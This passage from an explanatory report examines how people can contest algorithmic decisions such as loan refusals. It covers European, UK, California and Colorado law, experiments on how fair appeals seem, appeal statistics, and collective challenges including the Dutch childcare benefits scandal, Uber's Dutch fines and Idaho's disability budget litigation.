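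In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled that people are entitled to an explanation, not just a formula, of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. If the company pleads trade secrets, a court or regulator must weigh them against the person's rights. The GDPR normally requires an answer to a request within one month, but it doesn't say what a reviewer must do with an objection to the standard itself. Someone in Beth's position can give her view and may be told that the bank applied its threshold correctly.

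The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by automated means, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must give people information about the decision, let them make representations, and enable them to obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that phrase covers. The change moves protection from before the decision to after it, so people's protection depends more on whether they appeal.

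The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. Under Article 86, a person can ask a deployer to explain the role a high-risk system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include credit scoring. The right does not depend on full automation, so it can apply when a loan officer made a real choice, but it does not entitle anyone to a review. Under Article 85, any person or organisation can complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the act. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article does not require it to rule on the complainant's own case.

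The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it relies on systems being classified as high-risk, so it will probably be of little use to a refused borrower before then.

### California and Colorado

Businesses must comply with California's privacy regulations on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. The regulations let people opt out of automated decision-making for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or credit. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who understands the system's output, considers what the person submits and can change the decision. The underlying statute exempts data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main federal law on financial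 privacy, so many bank loans fall outside these rules.

Colorado's law takes effect on the same day. Senate Bill 26-189, signed on 14 May 2026, covers decisions in fields such as lending, employment, insurance and public benefits. It applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act*, Colorado has no blanket exclusion like California's for systems whose outputs receive meaningful human review. A Colorado bank therefore can't avoid the law just by having an officer check each score.

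Other exclusions may matter more as banks adopt language models. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review of administrative processing. A summary that mentions a missed payment but omits the illness that caused it could determine the outcome of an application, yet the bank might argue that the tool only summarised.

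A refused applicant in Colorado has rights to notice, correction and review. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the act, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the deployer has 30 days after an adverse decision to describe the system's role in plain language. The applicant can then ask for the personal data it used and have factual mistakes corrected. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026) notes that the correction right applies even where the state's general privacy law exempts financial data, but does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. Ana could therefore have the court judgment removed, but Beth could not demand a correction to her score of 0.8 or to the threshold, which is not personal data.

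According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*, the act requires the reviewer to have training and the authority to override the decision, to consider the relevant primary evidence, and not to default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the principal factors behind it. Deployers must keep records for at least three years after a decision (Holland & Knight, 2026), which would help anyone looking for patterns across appeals.

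But the act requires review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender could argue that a trained officer costs too much to review a refused loan of a few hundred dollars, although the people who want such loans may be the ones who most need a review. An applicant who disagrees cannot sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. The deployer is therefore the first to decide how much a wrongful refusal must matter before someone has to review it, which is another value choice.

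It is also uncertain when enforcement will begin. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law that this act replaced, and the US Department of Justice supported the company. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) describes an order that a federal magistrate judge issued on 27 April with both sides' agreement. Under the order, xAI may seek an injunction as late as 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under the old law or any replacement. The attorney general will not enforce the old law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. According to this account, the pause covers only the old law, but the timetable for xAI's request depends on rules under the new one. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as still suspended.

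Even without the lawsuit, early enforcement would probably be light. The attorney general's office published draft rules in October 2026 and said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that this statement is not binding (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). It asked that the duties take effect at least twelve months after the rules are final. It also wanted the rules to define "knowing" and "repeated" violations as systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors. Under that definition, the state would be unlikely to act for a single applicant who never received a proper review.

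### What experiments have found

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested whether the right to appeal makes people think a decision process is fairer. They gave 267 online participants a story about Kim, whose loan application a bank had rejected. They randomly varied whether the bank explained the decision, whether an employee checked cases in which the system had low confidence, whether Kim could appeal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. In one kind of appeal, Kim could object and send new information, and the original decision-maker would reconsider. In the other, a new human reviewer would make a fresh decision using the information Kim had already given.

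Participants rated the fairness of the procedure on seven items, each from −3 to 3. Either kind of appeal raised the average rating compared with no appeal, and the two kinds did not differ significantly. Explanations improved ratings of the information Kim received but had no detectable effect on overall procedural fairness. The employee's checks also had no detectable effect, and the data were about seven times as likely if the checks made no difference as if they made one.

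The appeal had its biggest effect on an item about whether Kim could get the decision corrected, which is close to asking whether there was an appeal. Two other items, about Kim's voice in the process and influence over the outcome, are more revealing.

| Average rating (−3 to 3) | No appeal | Appeal with new information | New decision by a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice in the process | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
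| Influence over the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

Ratings for voice rose by about a point and ratings for influence rose by less, but all of them stayed below zero. Participants apparently thought an appeal was better than nothing but still gave Kim little say. They were also judging a story that did not reveal how any appeal ended, and none of them had lost a loan or waited for a reviewer's answer.

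Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in the earlier study *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested appeals in social media moderation, the removal of posts or accounts that break a platform's rules. In a large online experiment, they compared several appeal designs with having no appeal. None of the designs made people see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

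The two results are compatible. Participants in the loan experiment answered detailed questions about procedure, including one where the option to appeal almost automatically raises ratings, while those in the moderation experiment made broader judgements. People may also expect a bank to take an appeal more seriously than a social media company would. The results give deployers little reason to assume that adding an appeal button will satisfy people.

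In *What's the Appeal?* (Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues, 2022), people chose between review processes that differed in the reviewer, the way the review worked and how long it took. They preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick outcome. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) proposes that people want control so that they can improve their chances of a good result, and that they prefer human review because they expect a human to be easier to influence than an algorithm. In the paper's online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives also had a stronger preference for human review.

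*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* tested human involvement in the original decision, again using the holiday rental case. Its 223 participants rated a human working with a system as more able and more benevolent than a system deciding alone. Ratings of ability and integrity predicted how fair people found the process. This seems to conflict with the loan experiment, where an employee's involvement made no difference. But that employee looked only at cases where the system was unsure, and people may not give a bank much credit for such limited review. Some participants in that experiment said that a human should make every final decision.

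### Perceived fairness and influence

None of these experiments measured whether an appeal changed a decision. Human influence is the degree to which people's wishes and arguments change what a system does, and people can feel they have it when they don't. Vaccaro (2020), in *Configuration and control in social media systems*, found that settings for controlling a social media feed made users more satisfied whether or not the settings worked. A courteous appeal process that almost never reverses a bank's refusals could presumably make applicants more satisfied too.

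An applicant whose appeal fails may also think the process is a sham, even if her letter helps persuade the bank to lower its threshold a year later. If the bank never tells her, a survey of her perceptions won't record her influence.

Fairness ratings of a procedure can also reflect people's opinions of the rule it serves. In the study with 223 participants, an exploratory analysis suggested that whether people agreed with the city's rental policy affected their view of the decision-maker's integrity, which in turn affected how fair they found the process. A deployer with low ratings might mistake objections to the policy for objections to its reviewers, and respond by training the reviewers to be more polite.

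Measuring a challenge's influence directly requires comparing decisions made with and without it. A bank could ask two groups of reviewers to decide the same sample of appeals, after removing the applicants' statements from one group's files. If both groups reach the same decisions, the statements had no effect on those decisions, however applicants felt about writing them. This would test only influence over single decisions. To measure influence over rules, the bank would have to trace which objections reached the people who set the rules and what those people changed.

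### How often people appeal and win

People rarely appeal refusals by Medicare Advantage plans, the private US health plans that cover many older Americans and often require the insurer's approval before treatment. In 2023, these plans fully or partly refused about 3.2 million requests for approval, according to KFF, a health-policy organisation that compiled data insurers reported to the federal government. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7 percent of those refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7 percent of the refusals they reconsidered. These figures cover refusals by staff as well as by software.

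The figures are quite different for plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. KFF (2025), in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023*, counted 73 million refused claims for care from in-network providers. Patients appealed fewer than 1 percent of these refusals, and insurers upheld 56 percent of those appealed.

People who appeal are not a random sample of those refused, so the success of four in five Medicare Advantage appeals doesn't show that four in five refusals were wrong. Let a be the share of refusals that people appeal and w the share of those appeals that succeed. The share of all refusals that an appeal would have reversed is at least aw, if everyone who didn't appeal would have lost, and at most aw + (1 − a), if they would all have won. For the Medicare Advantage figures, that range is about 10 percent to about 98 percent, and the data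 alone can't narrow it.

Doctors probably appeal an insurer's refusal when they expect to win, which would make the success rate higher than if every refusal were appealed. But some patients with strong cases are too ill, too busy or too discouraged to appeal. A reversal also doesn't prove that the insurer made a mistake with the information it had. The doctor may have left out a test result and sent it with the appeal.

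Selection also makes it hard to judge an appeal process by its success rate. Suppose a bank refuses 500 people, 40 of them because of a wrong record. The appeal form is difficult, so only 30 of those 40 people appeal, along with 10 of the other 460. The bank corrects the 30 errors and rejects the other 10 appeals, for a success rate of 75 percent. When the bank introduces a simpler form, 38 of the 40 appeal, but so do 114 of the others, and the success rate falls to 25 percent. The process has improved, since it corrects eight more errors, but a regulator who looked only at the success rate would think it had got worse.

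A low success rate for appeals can hide a disputed value. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, the 0.9 threshold led the bank to refuse 340 people who would have repaid. If all of them appealed against the threshold and the reviewers applied it faithfully, every appeal would fail, and the bank could report that its reviewers had found no errors in 340 refusals.

### Why most appeals leave values alone

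People try to challenge values through appeals. Vaccaro and her co-authors read the appeals that participants in the moderation experiment wrote. Some participants argued that the decision was wrong, while others attacked the goal of moderating content, the use of automation, or the inconsistency of the whole system. Before the loan experiment, Yurrita and her colleagues asked 58 people what they would contest about a refused home loan. Of these, 28 mentioned the factors behind the decision or their weights, and 10 mentioned the use of AI.

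An appeal process usually can't do much with such arguments, because it exists to check a decision against a rule. *User Appeals*, a guide from TSPA, a professional association for people who work in trust and safety at online platforms, says that appeals help correct errors and give users a voice. They also show how well users understand a platform's policies, according to the guide, which can help the platform explain those policies better. A user who understands a policy perfectly but thinks it is wrong doesn't fit easily into this scheme. The platform may treat her objection as a misunderstanding and respond with a clearer explanation of the policy.

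Under Facebook's former "real name" policy, automated systems repeatedly suspended the accounts of Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) recounts that many users appealed, but Facebook did not change the systems. After Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, he used the *Washington Post* to urge others to fight back too. Facebook changed its process only after the community had turned to the press. The suspensions were errors by the policy's own standard, since the names were real, but the dispute was also about values, because some users thought that nobody should have to use a real name at all. Individual appeals fixed some of the errors but left both the faulty detection and the policy in place.

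A reviewer often has a good reason not to change a rule for one person. If an officer approves Beth at 0.8 because she argues well, the other 299 applicants with the same score are still refused. The bank would then favour articulate or persistent people, which may be worse than a high threshold for everyone. Participants in the loan experiment were divided about this. In their written comments, 44 of the 267 discussed the merits and drawbacks of a standard process that treats everyone alike, while 17 stressed that the bank should sometimes consider individual circumstances.

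The officer should therefore probably refuse Beth's appeal, but before closing the file he should pass her objection to someone who can change the threshold for all 300. Most appeal processes lack that step. The legal rights in Europe, California and Colorado don't provide it either, because they apply to a decision about one person and don't entitle her to have the rule reconsidered.

### From appeals to a review of the rule

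*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* sets out several ways to connect appeals of single decisions to changes in the rules. Deployers would have to respond to substantial points and keep a public register of appeals, outcomes and any resulting rule changes. They would periodically review recurring issues, accept petitions to amend a rule, and explain publicly how appeals led them to refine their policies.

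A bank could begin by giving each appeal a code for its grounds. Suppose it receives 200 appeals in a year.

| Grounds of appeal | Appeals | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | 120 | 90 |
| New evidence | 50 | 30 |
| Objection to an input | 10 | 0 |
| Objection to the threshold | 20 | 0 |

If the bank published only the totals, readers would see that 60 percent of appeals succeeded but not that every objection to a rule failed. With the breakdown, a charity or a journalist can see those failures and ask about them.

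The codes need careful design, because a list of grounds can leave out an objection just as a loan form can leave out a fact about someone's life. If the bank has no code for objections to the threshold, its staff will file Beth's appeal under "other" or, worse, as a failed claim of error. Applicants should be able to choose one or more codes themselves, and a reviewer who changes their choice should have to explain why.

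Publishing totals may not change anything, so the bank also needs a trigger that obliges it to review a rule. To catch errors, it could count successful appeals, such as those won with a job contract. When people object to the values behind a rule, the bank has to count even rejected objections, because a reviewer who follows the rule will reject them all. For example, if the threshold drew 20 objections in one year, the bank could require the managers who set it to publish the ratio of harms it implies, consider alternatives and give reasons for keeping or changing it.

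A numerical trigger favours groups whose members know how to appeal, and applicants can now use software to write their letters in bulk. A rule that badly harms five people a year would never reach 20 objections, but a charity could petition for a review on their behalf without waiting for more people to be harmed. The bank could also set the trigger so high that nothing reaches it, which is a reason to let a regulator or another outside body set it.

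*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* warns that organisations can win deference by displaying procedures that change little. Rule reviews can be abused in this way, because managers can hold one every year and always confirm the threshold. The public register makes this easier to detect, since anyone can compare the objections with the changes that followed. A bank may be right to keep its threshold after five reviews prompted by complaints, but it should by then have published five sets of reasons, and critics can check whether those reasons answer the applicants' objections.

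## Collective challenges through complaints, courts and public pressure

A bank that is satisfied with its approval threshold has little reason to review it, and a single refused applicant can seldom change that. Groups have more money, more evidence and more places to apply pressure, but many of their challenges take years, and institutions are practised at resisting them.

### Why one person is often not enough

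In the example with 1,000 applicants, the 0.9 threshold led the bank to refuse 340 people who would have repaid. Suppose each borrowed elsewhere at an extra cost of $300, and challenging the threshold would cost $20,000 in legal and statistical work. Together they lost $102,000, but none would spend $20,000 to recover $300. If they shared the cost, each would pay about $59. They would still have to find one another, and each would be tempted to let the others pay, since a lower threshold would help everyone.

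Some evidence also appears only across many cases. In the earlier example with two districts, the bank refused 40 percent of northern applicants and 60 percent of southern ones, but a refused southerner sees only her own refusal. If she finds ten applicants from each district and counts four refusals in the north and six in the south, she has learned little. Even if the bank refused half of the applicants in both districts, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. If she found 100 applicants from each district and counted 40 refusals in the north and 60 in the south, chance would produce a gap at least that large less than one time in a hundred under the same assumption. A debt-advice charity might have that many clients, but it would also need to hear from approved applicants, who have less reason to visit.

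Like an appeal, a lawsuit can help one person without changing the rule. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), Pi, Lichner and colleagues describe how Arkansas introduced a scoring tool that sharply cut home care for nearly half of the people it assessed. When some of them sued, the state made exceptions for individual plaintiffs and granted back pay, but it resisted an audit of the algorithm.

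### What groups need

In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) set out three conditions for the public to contest how companies use AI: the capacity to organise, a separation of powers, and independent information. They apply theories of democracy, including Pettit's, to private firms.

People can organise if they are able to find others with the same concern, pool their resources and turn the concern into a demand. One way to organise is to form a data cooperative, which negotiates with companies over its members' data. A cooperative of borrowers might let a lender train models on their repayment records only if the lender published its threshold.

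Most complaint procedures deal with one person at a time. A class action needs a recognised legal wrong and proof of who caused it, and some courts also require a concrete injury, which rules out a challenge to a system that has not yet harmed anyone. If a court must assess each person's damages separately, the likely payment may be too small to attract a lawyer. Cohen and Suzor add that easier access to the courts achieves little unless the law already limits what a company may do. They therefore want groups to have formal ways to negotiate the rules, with published criteria for who may take part. Companies that consult outsiders informally tend to pay more attention to groups that represent a lot of revenue.

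Separation of powers means that several people or bodies share a decision, can check one another and have to explain themselves. Cohen and Suzor borrow an example from drug manufacturing, where a production manager needs the chief executive's signature to overrule a quality manager's adverse finding. A bank could apply the same rule when its lending managers want to overrule an auditor who thinks the threshold is too high. The signature would make a named person answerable and leave a record that outsiders could request. Customers can also act as a check. For example, a government agency can write public values into its contract with an AI supplier, and the law could let public-interest groups enforce that contract.

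Checks inside a company often fail because the people doing the checking depend on it. The members of an AI ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned en masse after the company failed to consult them on plans for taser-equipped drones in schools. Cohen and Suzor recommend legal protection against arbitrary dismissal and rules against conflicts of interest. They also think a body that can remove someone should have to give reasons. In late 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without clearly explaining why, and pressure from employees and investors soon brought him back.

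Independent information is information that the company does not control. In a public incident-reporting system, for example, affected people file their own reports and others can look for patterns. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, already use the site Turkopticon to warn one another about bad requests. Cohen and Suzor also suggest a right to request information from companies, like the right to request government documents. Companies can obstruct both approaches by blocking researchers or claiming trade secrecy, and much new AI regulation still relies on firms to report on themselves. What firms choose to publish also matters. Cohen and Suzor cite evidence that the contents of platforms' political advertising archives influenced which stories journalists covered during elections.

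Cohen and Suzor offer these conditions as a starting point for designing institutions, but do not test them. They acknowledge that dividing power has the drawback of slowing decisions. For example, a bank that needed three signatures to change its threshold would take longer to lower a threshold that was too high.

### How 43 challenges unfolded

Pi and colleagues studied 43 real cases in which people or groups challenged institutions over AI. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", which produced 296 results. They added cases from the press and two academic collections, removed duplicates and screened 87 candidates. To qualify, a case needed an identifiable challenger who made a specific demand of an identifiable institution. They stopped collecting when further cases added no new kinds of challenge,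 response or outcome. One researcher coded all the cases, and two others each checked half.

As Pi and colleagues acknowledge, this method favours disputes that reached a newspaper, a court or a regulator. It would miss a complaint that a bank settled quietly or ignored until the customer gave up. The researchers also selected for variety, so the proportions among the 43 cases are weak evidence of how often challenges succeed. Some of the cases concern copyright, chatbots or data centres, which have little to do with decisions about individuals.

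Pi and colleagues distinguish four kinds of challenger. Affected individuals usually respond to a loss by filing a complaint or a lawsuit. Public-interest groups support them, or act for a whole population when the harm is too diffuse for any one person to challenge. Unions, professional bodies and employees often object before any harm occurs. In 2018, for example, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. Regulators usually hold power over companies, but Pi and colleagues count them as challengers when gaps in the law or a company's location abroad prevent them from enforcing their decisions.

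Institutions pushed back in six ways.

| Response | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Workday, accused of discrimination by its hiring software, said that employers made the decisions | A US court let the claim proceed, and the case is unresolved |
| Denying or playing down harm | Arkansas officials stressed that some people had gained hours of care | The state replaced the tool in 2019 and settled in 2023 |
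| Restricting challenges | Clearview AI, a facial-recognition firm in New York, said that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it | A court rejected the argument |
| Justifying the algorithm | Detroit's police chief blamed an arrest based on a false face match on "poor investigative work" | A judge dismissed much of the lawsuit, but the police changed their policies |
| Avoiding scrutiny | Houston's school district said that its formula for rating teachers was proprietary | It agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers who could not challenge them |
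| Conceding little and delaying | Amazon appealed a €32 million French fine for monitoring staff and continued the monitoring | The dispute was still open in 2026 |

These labels do not show who was right. An institution with a sound defence would appear in the table beside one with a poor excuse, and Pi and colleagues accept that human operators are sometimes to blame. A successful challenge also does not prove that the challengers had better values. New Zealand's health service used a tool that gave some weight to ethnicity when ranking patients on surgical waiting lists, to offset existing inequities. Critics called it discriminatory. A review found the tool ethically justifiable, but the health service dropped it in 2024 and said clinical need should come first.

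Pi and colleagues found five factors that shaped the results of these challenges. Two were whether challengers could trace a tangible harm to a particular institution and whether they formed a visible coalition. Institutions also weighed what they would lose by giving way, which was less if they had an alternative ready. The other two factors were whether anyone could enforce a ruling and how the challengers framed the problem.

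Strength in one factor did not make up for weakness in another. Authors who sued Anthropic over pirated books in its training data had a court that could enforce copyright law, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion and destroy the datasets. Clearview AI's opponents in Europe were also well organised and had documented the harm. Regulators there fined the company €95.7 million, but it has paid little, because it has no European office or assets and says European law does not apply to it. The factors may predict new disputes less well, because Pi and colleagues derived them from the same cases the factors are meant to explain.

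The study sorts outcomes into four levels: remedies for individuals, changes to the system or its withdrawal, wider changes in law or practice, and little or no change. Challenges don't have to move through these levels in order. The chatbot company Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 before any of the lawsuits by harmed teenagers' families had ended. Gains can also be undone. In 2019, San Francisco banned its agencies from using facial recognition, but in 2024 voters let the police adopt surveillance tools and seek approval up to a year later. Thirteen of the 43 cases ended in the year they began, though in three of those the challengers got only a symbolic response or none.

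### A-level grades: a reversal within days

In 2020 the UK government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, used a statistical model to adjust the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. A-levels largely determine which university a student can attend. The model used each school's past results, partly to keep national grades in line with earlier years. According to Pi and colleagues, it lowered nearly 40 percent of grades and affected state schools most.

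The students contested the value Ofqual placed on keeping grades consistent between years. To keep them consistent, Ofqual had made a student's grade depend on earlier students' results at her school, so a strong student at a school with weak results could lose a university place. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the system "robust" and "dependable". Within days of the results, after street protests and threats of legal action, the government restored the teachers' grades. Senior officials resigned, and Parliament held an inquiry.

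Circumstances strongly favoured the students. They all learned of the harm on the same day, they knew which body had caused it, and the government had the teachers' grades ready as an alternative. Teachers differ in how generously they grade, so this alternative was not necessarily better. Drake, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Legal contestation of artificial intelligence-related decision-making in the United Kingdom*, point out that the episode did not involve AI. But the students objected to what the model counted, and would have had the same complaint about a more sophisticated one.

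### Dutch childcare benefits: eight years

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly ordered families to repay childcare benefits. Its algorithm treated dual or foreign nationality as a risk factor. The dispute over values was about whether the state may treat a person's nationality as a reason to suspect fraud.

This harm was much harder to see than a lowered exam grade. Each family received its own demand for money, and a parent could dispute the sum without learning that her nationality had raised her risk score. Pi and colleagues record that the authority defended the algorithm and avoided scrutiny. Parents, public-interest groups and oversight bodies all joined the challenge. An audit confirmed the discrimination in 2019, a parliamentary inquiry followed, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in 2021.

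The authority abandoned the system about eight years after the wrongful demands began. The families could also claim error, because they had not owed the money. The two claims needed different remedies, because removing nationality from the model would protect future applicants without repaying the families. The government began work on compensation and reform in 2021 and was still working on them when Pi and colleagues published their study in 2026.

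### Uber drivers: six years and an appeal

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint covered poor information, transfers of data outside the EU, and automated decisions to disconnect drivers from the platform. Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority investigated. It fined Uber €10 million in 2023 over the information, €290 million in 2024 over the transfers, and €824,990,000 in August 2026 over the automated decisions.

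The Dutch authority found that between 2018 and 2022, without any human involvement, Uber's software suspended drivers suspected of fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent removals. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the company also called the fine disproportionate, because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud. The regulator based the fine on Uber's turnover, so it is large enough to matter to the company even if few drivers lost their accounts.

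The drivers argued that software alone should not be allowed to cut off someone's income, and the decision supports them only on that point. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) explains that the law does not prohibit scoring or deactivating drivers. Uber could keep the same minimum rating if a person with real authority considered each case. A driver who thinks passengers' ratings are a poor reason to end someone's work would need a different challenge.

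The Dutch authority says that Uber has stopped the practice. The period it examined ended in 2022, two years after the complaint. The complaint may have contributed to the change, but the published accounts do not establish that it did. Uber has appealed the fine and is still contesting the two earlier fines from the same complaint. According to an analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR has been annulled or is under challenge. The drivers receive nothing from the fine, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them request their data from Uber, is preparing a class action for compensation.

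### Disability budgets in Idaho: fourteen years and unfinished

In January 2012, adults with developmental disabilities sued the state of Idaho after its Department of Health and Welfare used a new tool to reduce their budgets, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents them. The plaintiffs qualified for care in an institution but lived at home or in the community, with support paid for by Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. They objected to the tool, the notices announcing the cuts, and the appeal hearings.

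Idaho claimed that the formula was a trade secret. As Pi and colleagues recount, the plaintiffs responded by challenging the secrecy itself. They argued that the state had given them no meaningful chance to contest the cuts and had therefore denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes something away. In March 2016 the court agreed. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) summarises that ruling, which found that the tool was so unreliable and arbitrary that it violated due process, and that the notices were inadequate. The department also had to make sure that a person had a suitable representative to help before it confirmed a cut.

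The plaintiffs contested how the state weighed a uniform formula against individual assessments of need that each person could understand and check. The court decided how the state must set a budget, but not how generous the budget should be.

The parties settled, and the court approved the agreement in January 2017. The department promised a new tool and aimed to finish it within two years. Until then, people could return to the budgets they had before the disputed tool if those were higher. According to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*, they could also copy their full assessment records and would receive clearer notices. When three years had passed without a new tool, the court set a deadline of June 2022, which the department missed.

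Part of the trouble was that the assessment's user's manual was also secret. The department had chosen the Supports Intensity Scale, which 20 other states and the District of Columbia use, according to the ACLU of Idaho. When the plaintiffs asked to see the manual in 2021, the publisher refused. The court ruled for the plaintiffs, and the publisher stopped working with Idaho, so the department had to start again. The plaintiffs' own lawyers had sat on the working group that evaluated the tool, but apparently nobody had thought to ask whether the manual could be made public.

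The department also caused some of the delay. It said federal officials wanted it to run the old and new tools side by side while it received extra pandemic funding. It decided to wait until those conditions expired in March 2024 and did not ask the court for more time. The plaintiffs also lost time by filing a contempt motion before completing the settlement's steps for resolving disputes, as the US District Court for the District of Idaho found in 2024.

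In November 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the two sides choose a new tool and reports to the judge. In March 2025 the judge held the department in contempt, though the decision was close because the department had made serious efforts. The penalty was mild. The department had to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for one year of monitoring, and the judge refused to strengthen the interim protections, a step that might have delayed the new tool further. After thirteen years on the case, the judge wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise the reform of a state agency.

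The settlement was still incomplete in 2026, ten years after the plaintiffs won in court. That year, Idaho's legislature cut payments to residential care providers, which employ the plaintiffs' carers, by $21.8 million, reversing part of a 2022 increase. News From The States reports that some lawmakers justified the cut by saying the increase had been meant partly for the new budget tool, which never arrived.

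### Bringing a collective challenge

These cases suggest five steps: documenting the harm, identifying who is responsible, choosing a forum, framing the claim and enforcing the result. For example, a debt-advice charity might want the bank to lower its threshold from 0.9 to 0.75.

The charity should start by keeping a consistent record of each time the bank refuses a client, including the client's score, the bank's reasons and the harm the refusal caused. Clients can request the data the bank holds on them, as the Uber drivers did, and let the charity combine the responses. If the lender is a public agency, the charity can also request official documents. Pi and colleagues cite a proposal for groups to coordinate such requests to build a record for later challenges, even if the first one fails. The charity will still lack figures on the people the bank approved, and should acknowledge this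 before the bank points it out.

The charity must next work out who can change what. The bank's managers set the threshold, but the "many hands" problem can still arise, so Pi and colleagues recommend mapping the system's supply chain early. The charity should also look for suppliers who could block a remedy. For example, Idaho's department was willing to share the manual, but the publisher was not.

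The choice of forum depends on whether an existing rule condemns the contested value. The Dutch families could appeal to a settled norm against discrimination. No comparable norm forbids a bank from treating a default as nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, so the charity would probably lose in court if it challenged the ratio directly. A regulator with power over lending standards might listen, and so might the bank's managers if newspapers reported the story. The charity can use several forums at once. Cohen and Suzor describe how critics exposed robodebt, an unlawful Australian scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients, through complaints, social media campaigns, a whistleblower, press coverage, class actions, an ombudsman, Senate inquiries and finally a royal commission.

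Pi and colleagues advise challengers to frame their claims around fair procedure, since an institution can usually win a technical argument about its own system. This worked for the plaintiffs in Idaho and the teachers in Houston, but it limits what a group can win. If the charity complains only that the bank never explained its threshold, the bank can publish an explanation and keep the threshold. The charity should therefore demand the explanation to get the ratio of harms on record, and argue separately that the ratio is too high. The students did better by attacking the value directly, but they had public sympathy and a government that could easily give way.

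If the bank agrees to change, the charity has to make sure that it does. Pi and colleagues treat enforcement as a separate stage, and the Idaho case shows what an agreement needs to cover. It should set a firm deadline, say what happens if the bank misses it, and require any new supplier to accept disclosure before the bank signs a contract. It should also say who pays for monitoring. In Idaho, the plaintiffs' lawyers had agreed to do the monitoring at their own expense. Most usefully, the agreement should protect applicants in the meantime. The bank might, for example, lend at a threshold of 0.8 until it finishes its review, so that any delay would hurt the bank as well as the applicants.

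## Giving stakeholders a part in setting the rules

A charity that campaigns against a bank's approval threshold usually starts after the bank has refused its clients. Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026), in *Designing for Proactive Accountability*, describe this as a common pattern in the governance of new technologies, which is often top-down and reactive and leaves marginalised communities little power to address harm until it has happened. The charity could spare its clients some of that harm by taking part while the bank was still choosing the threshold. Its influence would depend on what the bank had promised to do with the charity's views.

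### Levels of power

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) ranks arrangements by how much power an organisation hands to a democratic process, such as an assembly of people chosen by lot. At level 0, the organisation's leaders decide everything. The table applies the five higher levels to a bank that convenes a panel to discuss its threshold.

| Level | Power of the process | Example at the bank |
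|---|---|---|
| 1. Inform | Makes recommendations that the leaders interpret as they like | The panel says the bank refuses too many people, and managers decide what to do about it |
| 2. Specify | Writes a rule that takes effect unless the leaders amend or veto it by a procedure fixed in advance | The panel chooses a threshold of 0.8, which managers can veto only on published grounds |
| 3. Bind | Makes a decision that the leaders cannot veto if it is feasible and within the agreed scope | The bank has to use 0.8 |
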